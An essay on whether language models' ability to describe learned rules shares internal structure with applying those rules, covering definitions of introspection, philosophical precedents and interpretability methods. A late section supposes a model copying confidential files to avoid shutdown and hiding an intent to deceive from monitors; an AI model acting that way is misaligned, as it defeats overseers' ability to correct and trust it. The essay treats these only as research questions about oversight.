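# Whether introspection and generalisation are linked in language models, and what shared internal structure would imply

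## Reporting what was learned and applying it to new cases

Developers can take a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and train it further on a narrow task. The model sometimes gains two abilities that the task did not require. It may apply what it learned to new cases, which researchers call generalisation. It may also describe what it learned, or how it now behaves, when asked. This is often called introspection, although many researchers reserve that word for descriptions with the right kind of cause. Whether the two abilities rest on the same internal representations is an open question in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. The question matters in practice because asking a model how it will behave takes little effort, and the answer would deserve more trust if it came from the same source as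 the behaviour.

### How a language model computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. For each token, the model keeps a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The attention mechanism in each layer also uses information from the vectors of earlier tokens, so the vector for a word late in a sentence can depend on a word near the start.

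This running vector is the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes it as a shared memory for all the layers. At the bottom of the stack, it holds little more than the token's identity. At the top, the program multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The program uses those scores to pick the next token, appends it to the text and runs again. An activation is the value of this vector at one layer and one position while the model processes one text.

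The numbers inside the layers are the model's weights. Training sets them, and they do not change in ordinary use. The weights hold the fact that Paris is the capital of France whether or not a prompt mentions France. When a prompt does mention it, the weights produce activations that carry information about France, and those activations last only while the model is working on that text. A question about what a model "knows" can therefore be about lasting knowledge in the weights or temporary content in the activations.

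Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. For each example, the training program shifts the weights slightly to make the wanted output more probable. Researchers often freeze the original weights and train only an adapter, a small set of added weights. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has nearly 17 million entries, a LoRA adapter of rank 8 needs only 65,536, or about 0.4 per cent as many. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) fitted adapters of that rank to every layer of several open models. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained even less. They froze the whole model and adjusted only the input vectors of newly invented words, until using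 such a word in a request produced, for example, a single-sentence answer. Small additions suit this research because whatever the model has newly learned must depend on them, so an experimenter can switch them off piece by piece and see which abilities disappear.

A developer could also put the examples in the prompt without changing the weights, which is called in-context learning. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) contrasts this with out-of-context reasoning, where a model reaches a conclusion that requires reasoning, but none of that reasoning appears in the preceding text. The kind that matters most for introspection is when a model answers a new kind of question using facts or patterns that were in its training but not in the prompt.

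### A function learned from examples

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model only on inputs and outputs of the function f(x) = 3x + 2. The training texts contain lines such as f(4) = 14, f(10) = 32 and f(−1) = −1, but none of them states the rule.

The least demanding test is a new input of the same kind as those in training. If 7 never appeared in training, answering 23 counts as applying what was learned to a new case, but it is weak evidence that the model has the rule. A model that had memorised f(6) = 20 and f(8) = 26 could get 23 by averaging them. An input of 1,000, far outside the trained range, is harder to get right this way.

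New tasks are more demanding because the model has to combine what it learned about f with skills it already had, such as a general grasp of what an inverse is. The developer might ask which x gives 23, which requires inverting f even though every training line went from x to f(x). The developer might also ask for f(f(2)), which is 26 and requires using the first output as the next input.

Finally, the developer can ask what f does. A good answer is "it multiplies by three and adds two", or the equivalent line of code. The training data contained nothing like this description. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran experiments of this design in *Connecting the Dots*, and their models could sometimes both invert a function and define it.

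Generalisation, in the sense relevant to introspection, is the correct use of learned knowledge on inputs or tasks absent from training. It comes in levels, and a model can pass at one and fail at another. Findings about whether generalisation goes together with accurate description therefore need to specify which level was tested. For example, a model that interpolates well between known inputs but cannot define f may never have learned a rule that it could state.

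### When a description counts as introspection

A self-report is a model's answer, true or false, to a question about its own knowledge, preferences, behaviour or internal state. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. The last of the six steps in the account was reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan attributed the passage to imitation of the many human accounts of writing in the training text.

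Atkinson and colleagues count a self-report as introspection only if it has two properties. One is faithfulness, the degree to which the report matches what the model does, rather than what its trainers wanted it to do. If the training on f went slightly wrong and the model now computes 3x + 1, the faithful report is "three x plus one", not "three x plus two".

The other property is grounding. A self-report is grounded if the same internal state that produces the behaviour also causes the report. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) similarly requires that the description would have changed if the internal state had been different. Its example of a report that fails is a model correctly describing itself as "a transformer-based language model". The model can say this because its training included that statement, without inspecting its own architecture.

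A self-report is a confabulation if it is plausible but was not caused by the state it describes. The history given for the elephant poem is a false confabulation, but the sentence about transformers shows that a confabulation can also be true. As a human example of a true one, Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, imagine a reader of popular psychology who says "I am using the availability heuristic", the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The reader may well be right, because most people do use it. But the remark is not introspective, because the reader got it from a book rather than by noticing the heuristic at work.

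Morris and Plunkett argue that the cause of a self-report matters even when the report is true, because stored self-knowledge cannot cover every situation. A model that has only stored "I am risk-seeking" will repeat it in circumstances where it no longer holds, whereas a report that depends on the state itself should change when the state changes. They present this as something grounded reports could do in principle, and it still needs testing.

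Some researchers use a different standard, privileged access. In *Introspective Interpretability*, Li (2026) defines a model as having privileged access to itself if it describes itself more accurately than a second model describes it, when the second model has the same training and computing resources and can also see the first model's inputs and outputs. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the evidence for such access mixed.

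Researchers disagree about whether a model is introspecting when it reports on itself by looking at its own output. Comșa and Shanahan's "lightweight" definition counts such reports. Their example is sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the program picks each next token. A model can infer the setting from how erratic its text is, and because the setting affected the text, it is causally connected to the report. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object by describing someone who is woken after having their temperature taken, is shown the thermometer and correctly announces a fever. They argue that this isn't introspection, since anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer. Lindsey also excludes reports that a model could infer from its own earlier output. Li is more lenient and lets the model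 write some intermediate text, provided that another model could not work out the same explanation from that text alone.

On the question of shared representations, the stricter side has the better case. A model asked about f might first write out f(0) = 2 and f(1) = 5, then deduce the rule from those two lines. Its report would be faithful and would change if the function changed. But the model would be inferring the rule from its own behaviour, as an outsider would, so it need not hold the rule internally in any form it could verbalise directly.

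The same example shows why privileged access is a poor substitute for grounding. Anyone who knows that f is a straight line can recover it exactly from two outputs, so the model can't report f more accurately than a competent observer. Its report might still come directly from the state that computes f, in which case the model is introspecting even though it has no advantage over outsiders.

### Rules, habits and passing thoughts

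Self-reports also differ in what they are about, and findings about one kind do not automatically apply to another. "f multiplies by three and adds two" appears to be a statement about the world, since it mentions no model and a person could look it up. It is a report about the model only because the developer asked for the rule the model had learned, and because the rule also describes how the model completes lines of the training data.

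Evans reports that models trained to make risky financial choices afterwards described themselves as "risk-loving", although the training data never mentioned risk. Like the rule for f, the tendency to take risks is in the weights and persists across conversations. The self-description could arise in at least two ways. The model might work it out on the spot from whatever drives its choices, or training might have given it a stored belief about itself. Ackerman, in *Introspection in LLMs*, counts a description as introspection only if the model constructs it at the time, which excludes recalling a stored one.

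"I am thinking of bread" describes a present state, which exists briefly in the activations. Lindsey tested such a case by inserting the word "bread" into a model's reply where it did not belong. When asked about the word, the model answered that it was an accident. When Lindsey also added a vector representing bread to the activations just before the reply, the model answered that the word was intentional. The weights and the visible text were the same both times, so the difference in the answer must have come from the activations.

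The most demanding definition of introspection applies to reports on present states. Suppose an experimenter stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", and then asks what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about" and the stimulation makes it say "love" next. The report is true and the state caused it, but nothing in the model registered the thought before the word came out. Lindsey therefore also requires an internal representation of having the thought, and concedes that the experiments give only indirect evidence of one. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) adopt the same criteria in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. Atkinson and colleagues define introspection as faithful and grounded, which does not require this representation.

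### The link that holds by definition

Asking whether introspection and generalisation go together is difficult because reporting a learned rule is itself a form of generalisation. The model in the example was trained on pairs of numbers, so answering "What rule did you learn?" correctly means applying what it learned to a new case. Hewitt and colleagues call the step from examples of a behaviour to a description of it "a non-obvious form of generalization", and Treutlein and colleagues list questions about the definition of f among their tests of generalisation, alongside inversion and composition.

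Introspection and generalisation must be linked to some degree, because a model that could do nothing outside the format of its training could not report on that training either. Finding that models which generalise well also describe themselves well would not settle much, because some models are better than others at most things, and skill at unfamiliar questions would help with both.

A substantive link needs a common internal cause. In the example, fine-tuning would have produced a state that encodes "times three, plus two", and the model would use that state both to compute f(7) and to state the rule. Shared training is not enough, because the same data can have two separate effects. Some of the changed weights might turn inputs into outputs, while others make the phrase "3x + 2" likely whenever someone asks about f. Morris and Plunkett quote earlier researchers who raised this possibility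 about their own results. The shared part must also carry the content of the rule. The answer and the description both pass through the residual stream, but that does not establish a substantive link, since everything the model does passes through it.

The two arrangements can look identical from the outside, because both models answer 23 and state the rule correctly. Editing the stored rule would distinguish them. If an experimenter could change the shared state to "times four, plus two", the model would answer 30 for f(7) and its description would change to match. With two separate stores, the same edit to the one that does the arithmetic would also change the answer to 30, but the model would still describe the old rule, which would now be incorrect.

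Experiments of roughly this form exist for familiar concepts. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers gave a model prompts about the capital, language, continent and currency of France and replaced the internal pattern for "France" with the one for "China". The model answered Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan, so one representation was evidently used for all four answers. But France had appeared countless times in the model's original training, and the prompts called up the concept. The experiment doesn't show whether a rule learned from a few thousand fine-tuning examples takes the same widely usable form.

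## The argument that both abilities share a basis

Replacing "France" with "China" works because the model already has a concept of France that many of its computations use. There is an argument for expecting newly learned knowledge to behave in the same way, provided that the model can apply it widely. It has three premises:

1. Knowledge that carries over to many new tasks must be in a form that many parts of the model can read.
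2. The machinery that produces verbal reports reads the same form.
3. Training favours writing such knowledge once, in that form, over keeping a separate copy for each task.

If these steps are correct, a model will tend to be able to report information it can use widely, but not information confined to the pathway for one task. Philosophers and psychologists debated versions of these steps decades before language models existed, often using people's knowledge of grammar as the example.

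### Knowledge that serves many purposes

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, distinguished beliefs from "subdoxastic" states, which help to cause beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. English speakers can tell whether new sentences are grammatical, and Stich assumes for the sake of argument that they do this using stored rules. Suppose a linguist believes one such rule, r, and comes to believe that if r is true, Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. She will conclude that Chomsky is seriously mistaken. An ordinary speaker who comes to believe the same conditional will not draw that conclusion, because their brain only stores r for processing sentences. Both have r stored, but only the linguist can combine it with any of her other beliefs. Stich calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous" for this reason.

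The philosopher of language Gareth Evans made a similar point with an example retold in Wright's *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (1986). A rat that gets sick from a poisonous food then avoids that food, and the state that causes the avoidance has no other effect. A person who believes the food is poisonous can avoid it too, but can also keep it away from the family or take small daily doses to build up resistance. Gareth Evans thought that a speaker's tacit knowledge of grammar was more like the rat's state. In a passage quoted in *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), he called this knowledge "inferentially insulated" and held that it shows only in speaking and understanding.

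His "generality constraint" applies the same idea to the parts of a thought. Anyone who can think that Paris is large and that Rome is old must also be able to think that Paris is old. *The generality of particular thought* objects to two arguments for a strong version and defends a weaker one. The premise about language models requires only that knowledge which does recombine freely has parts that other processes can use, not that the constraint holds for every possible thinker.

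These precedents help to settle what "many new tasks" means. Speakers apply the rules of grammar to endless new sentences but can rarely, if ever, state them, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* notes. If applying rules to new sentences counted as wide use, grammar would be a counterexample to the argument. On Gareth Evans's view it isn't one, because every use of grammar belongs to the same project. For the same reason, computing 3x + 2 for larger inputs is weaker evidence of wide use than inverting the function, which uses the rule for a different purpose.

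Grammar is a counterexample to the argument if speaking, understanding and judging whether a sentence is grammatical count as three separate tasks, because it would then be widely usable but unreportable. If researchers decide what counts as a separate task only after seeing what a model can report, they can explain away any counterexample like this one. They need to settle the list of tasks before they test what the model can report.

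A sceptic can also deny that wide use requires a common form. Gareth Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, and so a hundred possible sentences. One speaker might have memorised the meaning of each sentence separately, while another knows the twenty words and one rule for combining them. Both understand every sentence in the language. A model that succeeds at a wide range of tasks could similarly have learned each one separately.

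The two speakers would, however, differ in how they learn and forget. The speaker who knows the words can understand a new sentence after meeting its parts in other sentences, and if an injury makes her lose one word, she also loses all ten sentences that contain it. Wright agrees that such evidence would be highly significant, but doubts that it shows knowledge of what the words mean, rather than brain states that happen to have this causal pattern. For language models, evidence from learning is more useful than evidence from forgetting. A model cannot have memorised the answers to a kind of question that its training never included, so success on such questions is evidence against the view that it has only a list of habits.

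### Speech as one more reader

Stich distinguishes beliefs by a second feature besides their links with other beliefs. If you believe something and somebody asks whether it is true, you will normally say that it is. The premise about verbal reports would explain why the two features go together, since speaking would be one more process that reads the common form. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, offer an explanation of this kind for people. According to global workspace theory, which Dehaene and Naccache helped to develop, the brain broadcasts selected information to many specialised processes, some of which produce speech.

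Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, calls a state "access-conscious" if its content is ready for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. Block's main example of a state that fails this test is blindsight. Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex say that they see nothing in part of their visual field, but can guess correctly whether a line shown there is vertical or horizontal. The information influences a forced choice but little else. A thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water in the blind area, although Block concedes that this example, borrowed from another researcher, involves some poetic licence. The patient can neither report the information nor put it to general use, as one would expect if the two abilities share a basis.

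But Block gives speech the least weight of the three, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states. So in principle a state can be available for reasoning but not for report. The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith thought this regularly happens. In *Beyond Modularity* (1992) she argued that children repeatedly recode what they know, a process she called representational redescription. A skill begins as a procedure that the rest of the child's mind can't use. The mind then recodes it in a form that other processes can use, and only later in a form that the child can put into words. When she asked children to draw a house that doesn't exist, the younger ones mostly changed the size or shape of parts or left some out, whereas older children might give the house wings. On this account, children can use knowledge flexibly for some time before they can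 report it.

The chimpanzee is a weak analogy for a language model, because it cannot put its knowledge into speech, while a language model produces only text and has been trained to describe almost every subject that people write about. Karmiloff-Smith's intermediate stage is harder to dismiss, because something similar might occur in a network. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that accurate self-report requires learned preferences to be in layers early enough for the model's existing mechanisms for verbal report to use them. Zou and colleagues describe a further obstacle, a gate that regulates whether information about an internal state reaches an answer. With the gate off, giving the model information about the position of a disturbance in its activations was not enough to restore its reports of that position. The premise is therefore safest in a qualified form, which is that the mechanisms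 for report can use widely readable content if it is in the right place and nothing blocks it.

The premise also allows reports to come from other sources. A later essay with the same title as Stich's, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes someone who can consciously judge that a principle of grammar is true, and who believes that Chomsky is mistaken if it is, but who is not disposed to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. A model that recites a stored description of itself, which would be a true confabulation, could similarly report a fact without being disposed to draw conclusions from it. The argument therefore supports the step from wide use to report more than the step from report to wide use. The second step also requires the assumption that the machinery of report reads only the common form.

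Verbal knowledge may not always be more flexible than non-verbal knowledge. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that verbal states are less sophisticated than they may first appear, that non-verbal states are more sophisticated, and that both meet the usual standards imperfectly. If that's right, researchers should expect differences of degree in models too, and should measure how widely a model can use a piece of knowledge instead of classifying it as "open" or "locked".

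### One copy or several

A single stored copy of a rule could support both wide use and verbal report, but a model might instead keep separate copies for calculating with the rule, inverting it and talking about it. The premise about training is meant to show that this is unlikely.

The argument for a shared basis is mostly that it avoids duplication. A list of the sentences in Gareth Evans's toy language has 100 entries, while the word-based account needs 21: ten names, ten predicates and the rule for combining them. With a thousand names and a thousand predicates, the list grows to a million entries and the word-based account to only 2,001. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* makes the same point about computation inside a model, where a common format would allow results to be "written once and read by many neural processes". Sharing should also help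 a model learn, because a correction made while practising one task would improve all the others that use the same content.

However, the saving depends on how many tasks need the content during training. Fine-tuning a model only on inputs and outputs of f gives it one task, and does not reward a form that would also help the model invert f or describe it. The solution that uses the least capacity may be a single copy in the pathway that does the arithmetic. In that case economy works against the conclusion, since the model would have stored the rule only once, but in a form that no other process could use. Models do seem to handle some information in a specialised way. Dehaene and colleagues point out that a model tracks the number of characters in a line, which helps it predict line breaks, but that this count does not normally enter the set of contents the model is poised to report unless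 a task explicitly calls for it.

A defender can reply that fine-tuning builds on the original training, which covered an enormous variety of tasks and so should have produced concepts that many parts of the model can use. If the quickest way to reduce errors on the new examples is to strengthen a concept the model already has, such as "three times" or "cautious", then every part of the model that already uses that concept will have access to the new knowledge. Experiments are needed to show whether fine-tuning reuses concepts in this way.

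If the reply is right, the premise should hold best for knowledge that fits concepts the model already has, and worst for arbitrary new facts. The preferences that Atkinson and colleagues taught their models are nearly arbitrary, because each fictional character received five random weights, one for each attribute of a product such as a washing machine. Some models came to report these weights accurately, and their stored preferences had moved to earlier layers by then, but Atkinson and colleagues say they cannot explain the move. Pressure towards a single shared copy might explain it, but their experiments do not yet directly support this explanation.

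### The case from human psychology

The best-known evidence against trusting people's accounts of themselves comes from Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). It describes shoppers who were asked to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour using general theories about what causes what instead of looking inward.

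The argument predicts part of this finding. The bias towards the right-hand item influenced only one choice, and the shoppers had no other use for it, so it isn't surprising that they couldn't report it. But they still gave reasons, which shows that people can explain their behaviour fluently without drawing on the state that caused it.

Research on implicit learning challenges the argument more directly, because people in these studies seem to apply rules they can't state. In experiments that Arthur Reber began in the 1960s, participants memorised strings of letters that followed a hidden set of rules. They could then sort new strings by whether they obeyed the rules, and did so better than chance, but could say little about the rules themselves. In some later experiments, the skill even carried over to a new set of letters. Critics replied that participants had often learned something simpler,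 such as which pairs of letters were common, and could report these fragments when asked about them. If so, the reports were poor mainly because the experimenters had asked about rules that the participants had never learned.

The same thing could happen with a model. If it has learned that outputs of f go up by three each time the input goes up by one, it may answer "What is the formula?" badly but "How does the output change?" well. However, a more specific question can be leading, and might cause the model to work out an answer on the spot instead of reporting a belief it already had. Stich gives the example of an experiment by the psychologist E. H. Hess, in which men found a photograph of a woman more attractive after retouching had enlarged her pupils, but couldn't say why. Some might have noticed the pupils if Hess had asked about them. Stich thinks that such a question would make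 them form a new belief, possibly with the help of the subdoxastic state, rather than bring out one they already had.

Dehaene and Naccache accept that people can introspect, but think that the ability is largely limited to slow, step-by-step thinking. They suspect that models have a similar limit. When a model adds two numbers, they note, its account of the method has little to do with how it reached the answer. However, tasks that involve addition use the sum and don't need access to the method that produced it. The argument for a shared basis therefore implies that a model can report the sum, but not that it can report the method, so the addition case doesn't refute it. Any test of the argument has to specify whether it is about the sum or the method.

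### Four predictions

If the argument is sound, the abilities to report a rule and to apply it widely should emerge together during training. A developer can save copies of a model at regular intervals and test each on new inputs, new tasks and questions about the rule. Success on new inputs may well come first, since it requires only a locked pathway. It would count against the argument if, for a long period, the model could invert and compose f but couldn't say what f is. Karmiloff-Smith's theory suggests that such a period would occur, but a short one would be only weak evidence against a claim about tendencies.

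Intervening on the content behind one ability should also change the other, but the kind of intervention matters. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* describes an imaginary case that the philosopher Martin Davies used to show this. A speaker of the hundred-sentence language has memorised each sentence separately, in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. Two kinds of nutrient keep the cells alive, and when a supply fails, the speaker loses all the sentences that contain a certain word. The speaker never had an entry for that word, but it looks as if one has been lost.

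Ablation, which means removing a component to see which abilities suffer, can be misread in the same way. Both abilities might fail because the experimenter has removed something they merely depend on, such as the part that recognises a question as being about f. Editing the stored rule is more informative, because a shared dependency of that kind could hardly explain why the calculations and the description both change to match the edit. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* expresses doubt that even such tests could exclude every variant of Davies's case, but they exclude more than seeing both abilities fail after ablation does.

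The argument also implies that training a model's reports should change its behaviour. Li's definition of introspection requires that changes in a model's descriptions of itself change its behaviour, and vice versa. Li gives the example of a medical model that gives too much weight to the diagnosis a user has suggested. Suppose developers train it only to state that it ignores such suggestions. If the statement and the diagnoses depend on the same state, the diagnoses should improve too. If they don't, the model has only learned to make a false statement about itself. Li admits that it may be impossible to guarantee this consistency under every kind of intervention.

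Finally, knowledge that a model can't report should be narrow. To test this, researchers would collect things that a model does reliably but can't describe under any reasonable phrasing of the question, then check whether it can use the underlying rules in new tasks. A rule that the model could invert, compose and reason with, but never state, would be like a belief that a person acts on in many different ways but sincerely denies having. A few such rules could be exceptions, but if they were common, they would cast serious doubt on the premise about verbal reports.

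Editing an internal state or training a model to report it tests cause and effect better than observing whether models that report a state also use it widely, because differences in general ability could explain why a model does both or neither.

### What a shared basis would allow

The most attractive use of shared structure would be to trust what a model says about how it would behave in untested situations. A developer could ask a model whether it would copy confidential files if it expected its operators to shut it down, without staging the event. Trusting the answer also requires assuming that the state behind the report would control the model's behaviour in that situation. A model may accurately report a general preference for caution that governs its answers to investment questions, while a different state controls its behaviour in the middle of a long task under pressure. Shared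 structure in the cases researchers have examined doesn't show that the same state will control behaviour elsewhere.

A model may fail to describe a habit it picked up in training for reasons other than the knowledge being narrow, so a developer can't safely infer from the failure alone that the habit will stay confined to the contexts in which the model learned it. The gate that Zou and colleagues found could prevent the report, and so could a lack of skill. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls models' untrained descriptions of their learned behaviours unreliable and presents a method of training models to give better ones. If a little training is enough for a model to describe a habit accurately, its earlier failure to do so was poor evidence that the knowledge was narrow. Similarly, Stich would be more willing to call a person's inaccessible state a belief if some mechanism were actively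 blocking access to it, as psychoanalysts suppose happens with unconscious beliefs.

If training a report does change behaviour, developers could train a model to express the principles they want it to follow, and the shared state would carry the effect into its behaviour. This also assumes that the training alters the shared state and not just the route from that state to speech. The simplest change that produces the right words might well affect only the words, which is the objection about narrow fine-tuning in a new setting. Even if the training works, Li points out that by the time a model has learned to explain itself, its behaviour may have shifted so far that the explanations are no longer true. Developers might then have to keep producing new explanations as training goes on.

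Developers could also monitor a model's reportable content directly, by reading the concepts it is poised to express as it works, whether or not it expresses them. This might reveal an intention to deceive that never appears in the text. Such monitoring is enough only if whatever makes the behaviour dangerous passes through the reportable form. That is plausible for a new and complicated plan, which needs flexible reasoning, but less so for a well-practised habit that can run in a separate pathway. The tool must also capture everything in the reportable form. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes its own tool as approximate and incomplete. The basic version finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it could miss concepts that take two or more tokens to write.

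## What shared internal structure means and how it is measured

All of these uses assume that a model's reports and its behaviour depend on the same internal state. Agreement between the two is not enough to show this, because at least four internal arrangements can produce that agreement.

### Four ways to get the same correct report

The simplest arrangement is a shared state, in which the model uses a single representation of the rule f(x) = 3x + 2 both to calculate outputs and to describe the rule.

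The model might instead simulate its own behaviour. To answer a question about the rule, it works out that it would say 2 for f(0) and 5 for f(1), then infers the rule from those answers without writing them down. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, note that simulation could explain an earlier finding that fine-tuned models predict their own behaviour better than other models can.

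Fine-tuning could also have created separate copies of the rule, one for arithmetic and one for description. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) calls such a second copy a parallel structure that merely coincides with the state.

Finally, the report might come from a general theory of how such models behave. This is a poor explanation for the report of f, because no general theory predicts 3x + 2. It explains "I avoid giving medical advice" much better, because that is true of many chatbots and people often write it about them.

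Separate copies and general theories do not count as sharing, even when the reports are accurate, because editing the rule behind the arithmetic would not change the description. Morris and Plunkett call this causal bypassing in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, because the report is produced without using the state it describes.

Simulation is a harder case. The description would change after the edit, as it would with a shared state, and the report is grounded because the rule helped to cause it. But the reporting machinery receives only the answers 2 and 5, so the rule could still be in a form that only the arithmetic pathway can use. Suppose fine-tuning had also taught the model the exception f(1,000) = 0. A model that simulated a few small inputs would miss it, while a model that could read the stored rule might mention it. Simulation therefore shares the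 process that produces the behaviour, but not the widely readable representation of the rule that the argument for a link between report and wide use requires.

Even a fully shared state would not meet the strictest definitions of introspection. Singh and colleagues point out that a model uses its internal states to classify the sentiment of a text, and nobody calls that introspection. The claim that two tasks share internal structure is more modest, and researchers can test it without settling what counts as introspection.

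### Reading information from activations

The weakest evidence comes from probes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations. A linear probe computes

ŷ = g(Wh + b),

where h is the activation, W and b are learned numbers, and g turns the result into a prediction. To look for the rule, researchers could fine-tune many copies of a model on different functions and train a probe to predict the multiplier. If the probe worked both when the models calculated and when they described their functions, information about the multiplier would be present during both tasks.

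But as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, a probe's success doesn't show that the model depends on the information. The probe may not even be detecting the intended property. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical categories that relies on each word's identity, which usually determines its category. A useful check is to train a second probe on the input alone. Singh and colleagues did this for labels that earlier researchers had derived from models' internal states, and found that probes given only the input predicted the labels at least as well as the models did.

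Researchers can also compare directions. The weights of a linear probe form a vector, so they can train one probe on decisions and another on reports, then measure the angle between the two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.016, so even 0.2 is far above chance.

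Two concept vectors can have a high cosine similarity and still differ in the part that most affects the model's reports. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* divides concept vectors into two parts. One part, which the paper calls the J-space, consists of directions that, on average, dispose the model to say particular words now or later. This part typically held only 6 to 7 per cent of a concept vector's variance, but had most of the effect on the model's reports. Two vectors that matched in the other 93 per cent and were orthogonal in this part would have a cosine of 0.93.

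In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the direction of a probe identifies what a model uses. They instructed a model to judge factual statements deceptively and used a probe that detects truth. They broke the model's activations into thousands of features, then ranked these by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 on both lists. Removing features that were on both lists flipped the model's answer on up to 27 per cent of statements, compared with 6 per cent for features on only the probe-alignment list and 1 per cent for random ones. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips weren't a sign that it had stopped working.

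### Comparing the components behind each task

Stronger evidence comes from changing the model's activations. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two prompts and copy one component's activation from one run into the other. If M is a score for the output, a is the original activation and a + δ is the replacement, the effect is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a).

As *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) explains, a model with N components needs N separate interventions for every prompt. Attribution patching is a cheaper estimate. It uses the gradient ∇M, the rate at which the score changes with each number in the activation, to calculate

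Δ̂ = ∇M · δ.

One backward pass through the network, the same procedure that training uses, gives the gradient for every component at once.

Researchers can score how much a model's decisions depend on each of its components, do the same for its reports, and compare the two lists of scores using cosine similarity. Suppose a model has three components, with scores of (0.9, 0.1, 0.0) for decisions and (0.8, 0.2, 0.1) for reports. The dot product is 0.74 and the lengths of the vectors are about 0.906 and 0.831, so the cosine is 0.74 / (0.906 × 0.831), or about 0.98. If the scores for reports are instead (0.1, 0.2, 0.9), the cosine is only about 0.13, because reports depend mostly on a component that decisions don't depend on. Atkinson and colleagues used this measure to distinguish a group of models with accurate reports from a group with inaccurate ones, but it could not reliably classify individual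 models.

Cross-task patching tests such an overlap directly. Atkinson and colleagues ranked the weight matrices in an adapter by their importance for one task, switched on only the top k, and tested the model on the other task. They measured how much of the adapter's effect returned:

recovered fraction = 1 − D(full ‖ top k) / D(full ‖ none).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of next-token probabilities differ. If the divergence is 2.0 with the adapter off and 0.5 with ten matrices on, those ten recover 75 per cent of the effect. Ten random matrices provide a baseline.

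If the matrices that matter most for decisions also restore the reports, both tasks depend on them. But as with ablation, the matrices might only help the model recognise what the question is about. Atkinson and colleagues reduced this risk by training each small adapter on top of a frozen one that had already learned the same task for other characters, so the small adapter had little left to learn except the new character's preferences.

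### Swapping the content and blocking other routes

A swap tests whether the shared part carries the content of the rule. Suppose a model has one direction for "three" and another for "four", and put them in the columns of a matrix V. The method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* first finds how much of each direction the activation h contains:

c = V⁺h.

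V⁺ is the pseudoinverse, an extension of the ordinary matrix inverse to matrices that aren't square. The function σ then exchanges the two entries of c, and the new activation is

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c).

In two dimensions, let the direction for "three" be (1, 0), the direction for "four" be (0.6, 0.8), and the activation h be (2.3, 0.4). Then h is 2 times the first direction plus 0.5 times the second, so c = (2, 0.5). Dot products would have given 2.3 and 1.7 instead, because the directions overlap and each dot product would include part of the other direction's contribution. Swapping the entries of c gives (0.5, 2), a change of (−1.5, 1.5). Multiplying this change by V gives (−0.6, 1.2), so h′ is (1.7, 1.6). In a real model with thousands of dimensions, the part of the activation at right angles to both directions would stay the same.

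If both tasks use the swapped state, the calculations and the description should both change to match. But the direction for "four" might also make the model more likely to say the word "four", which could change the description without changing any rule. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* addresses a similar problem with a prompt asking how many legs a web-spinning animal has. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, perhaps only because the vector for "ant" already contained some of the vector for "six". Across prompts of this kind, however, swapping the unspoken concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the layers than swapping the answer did, so the model was using the concept before it had computed the answer.

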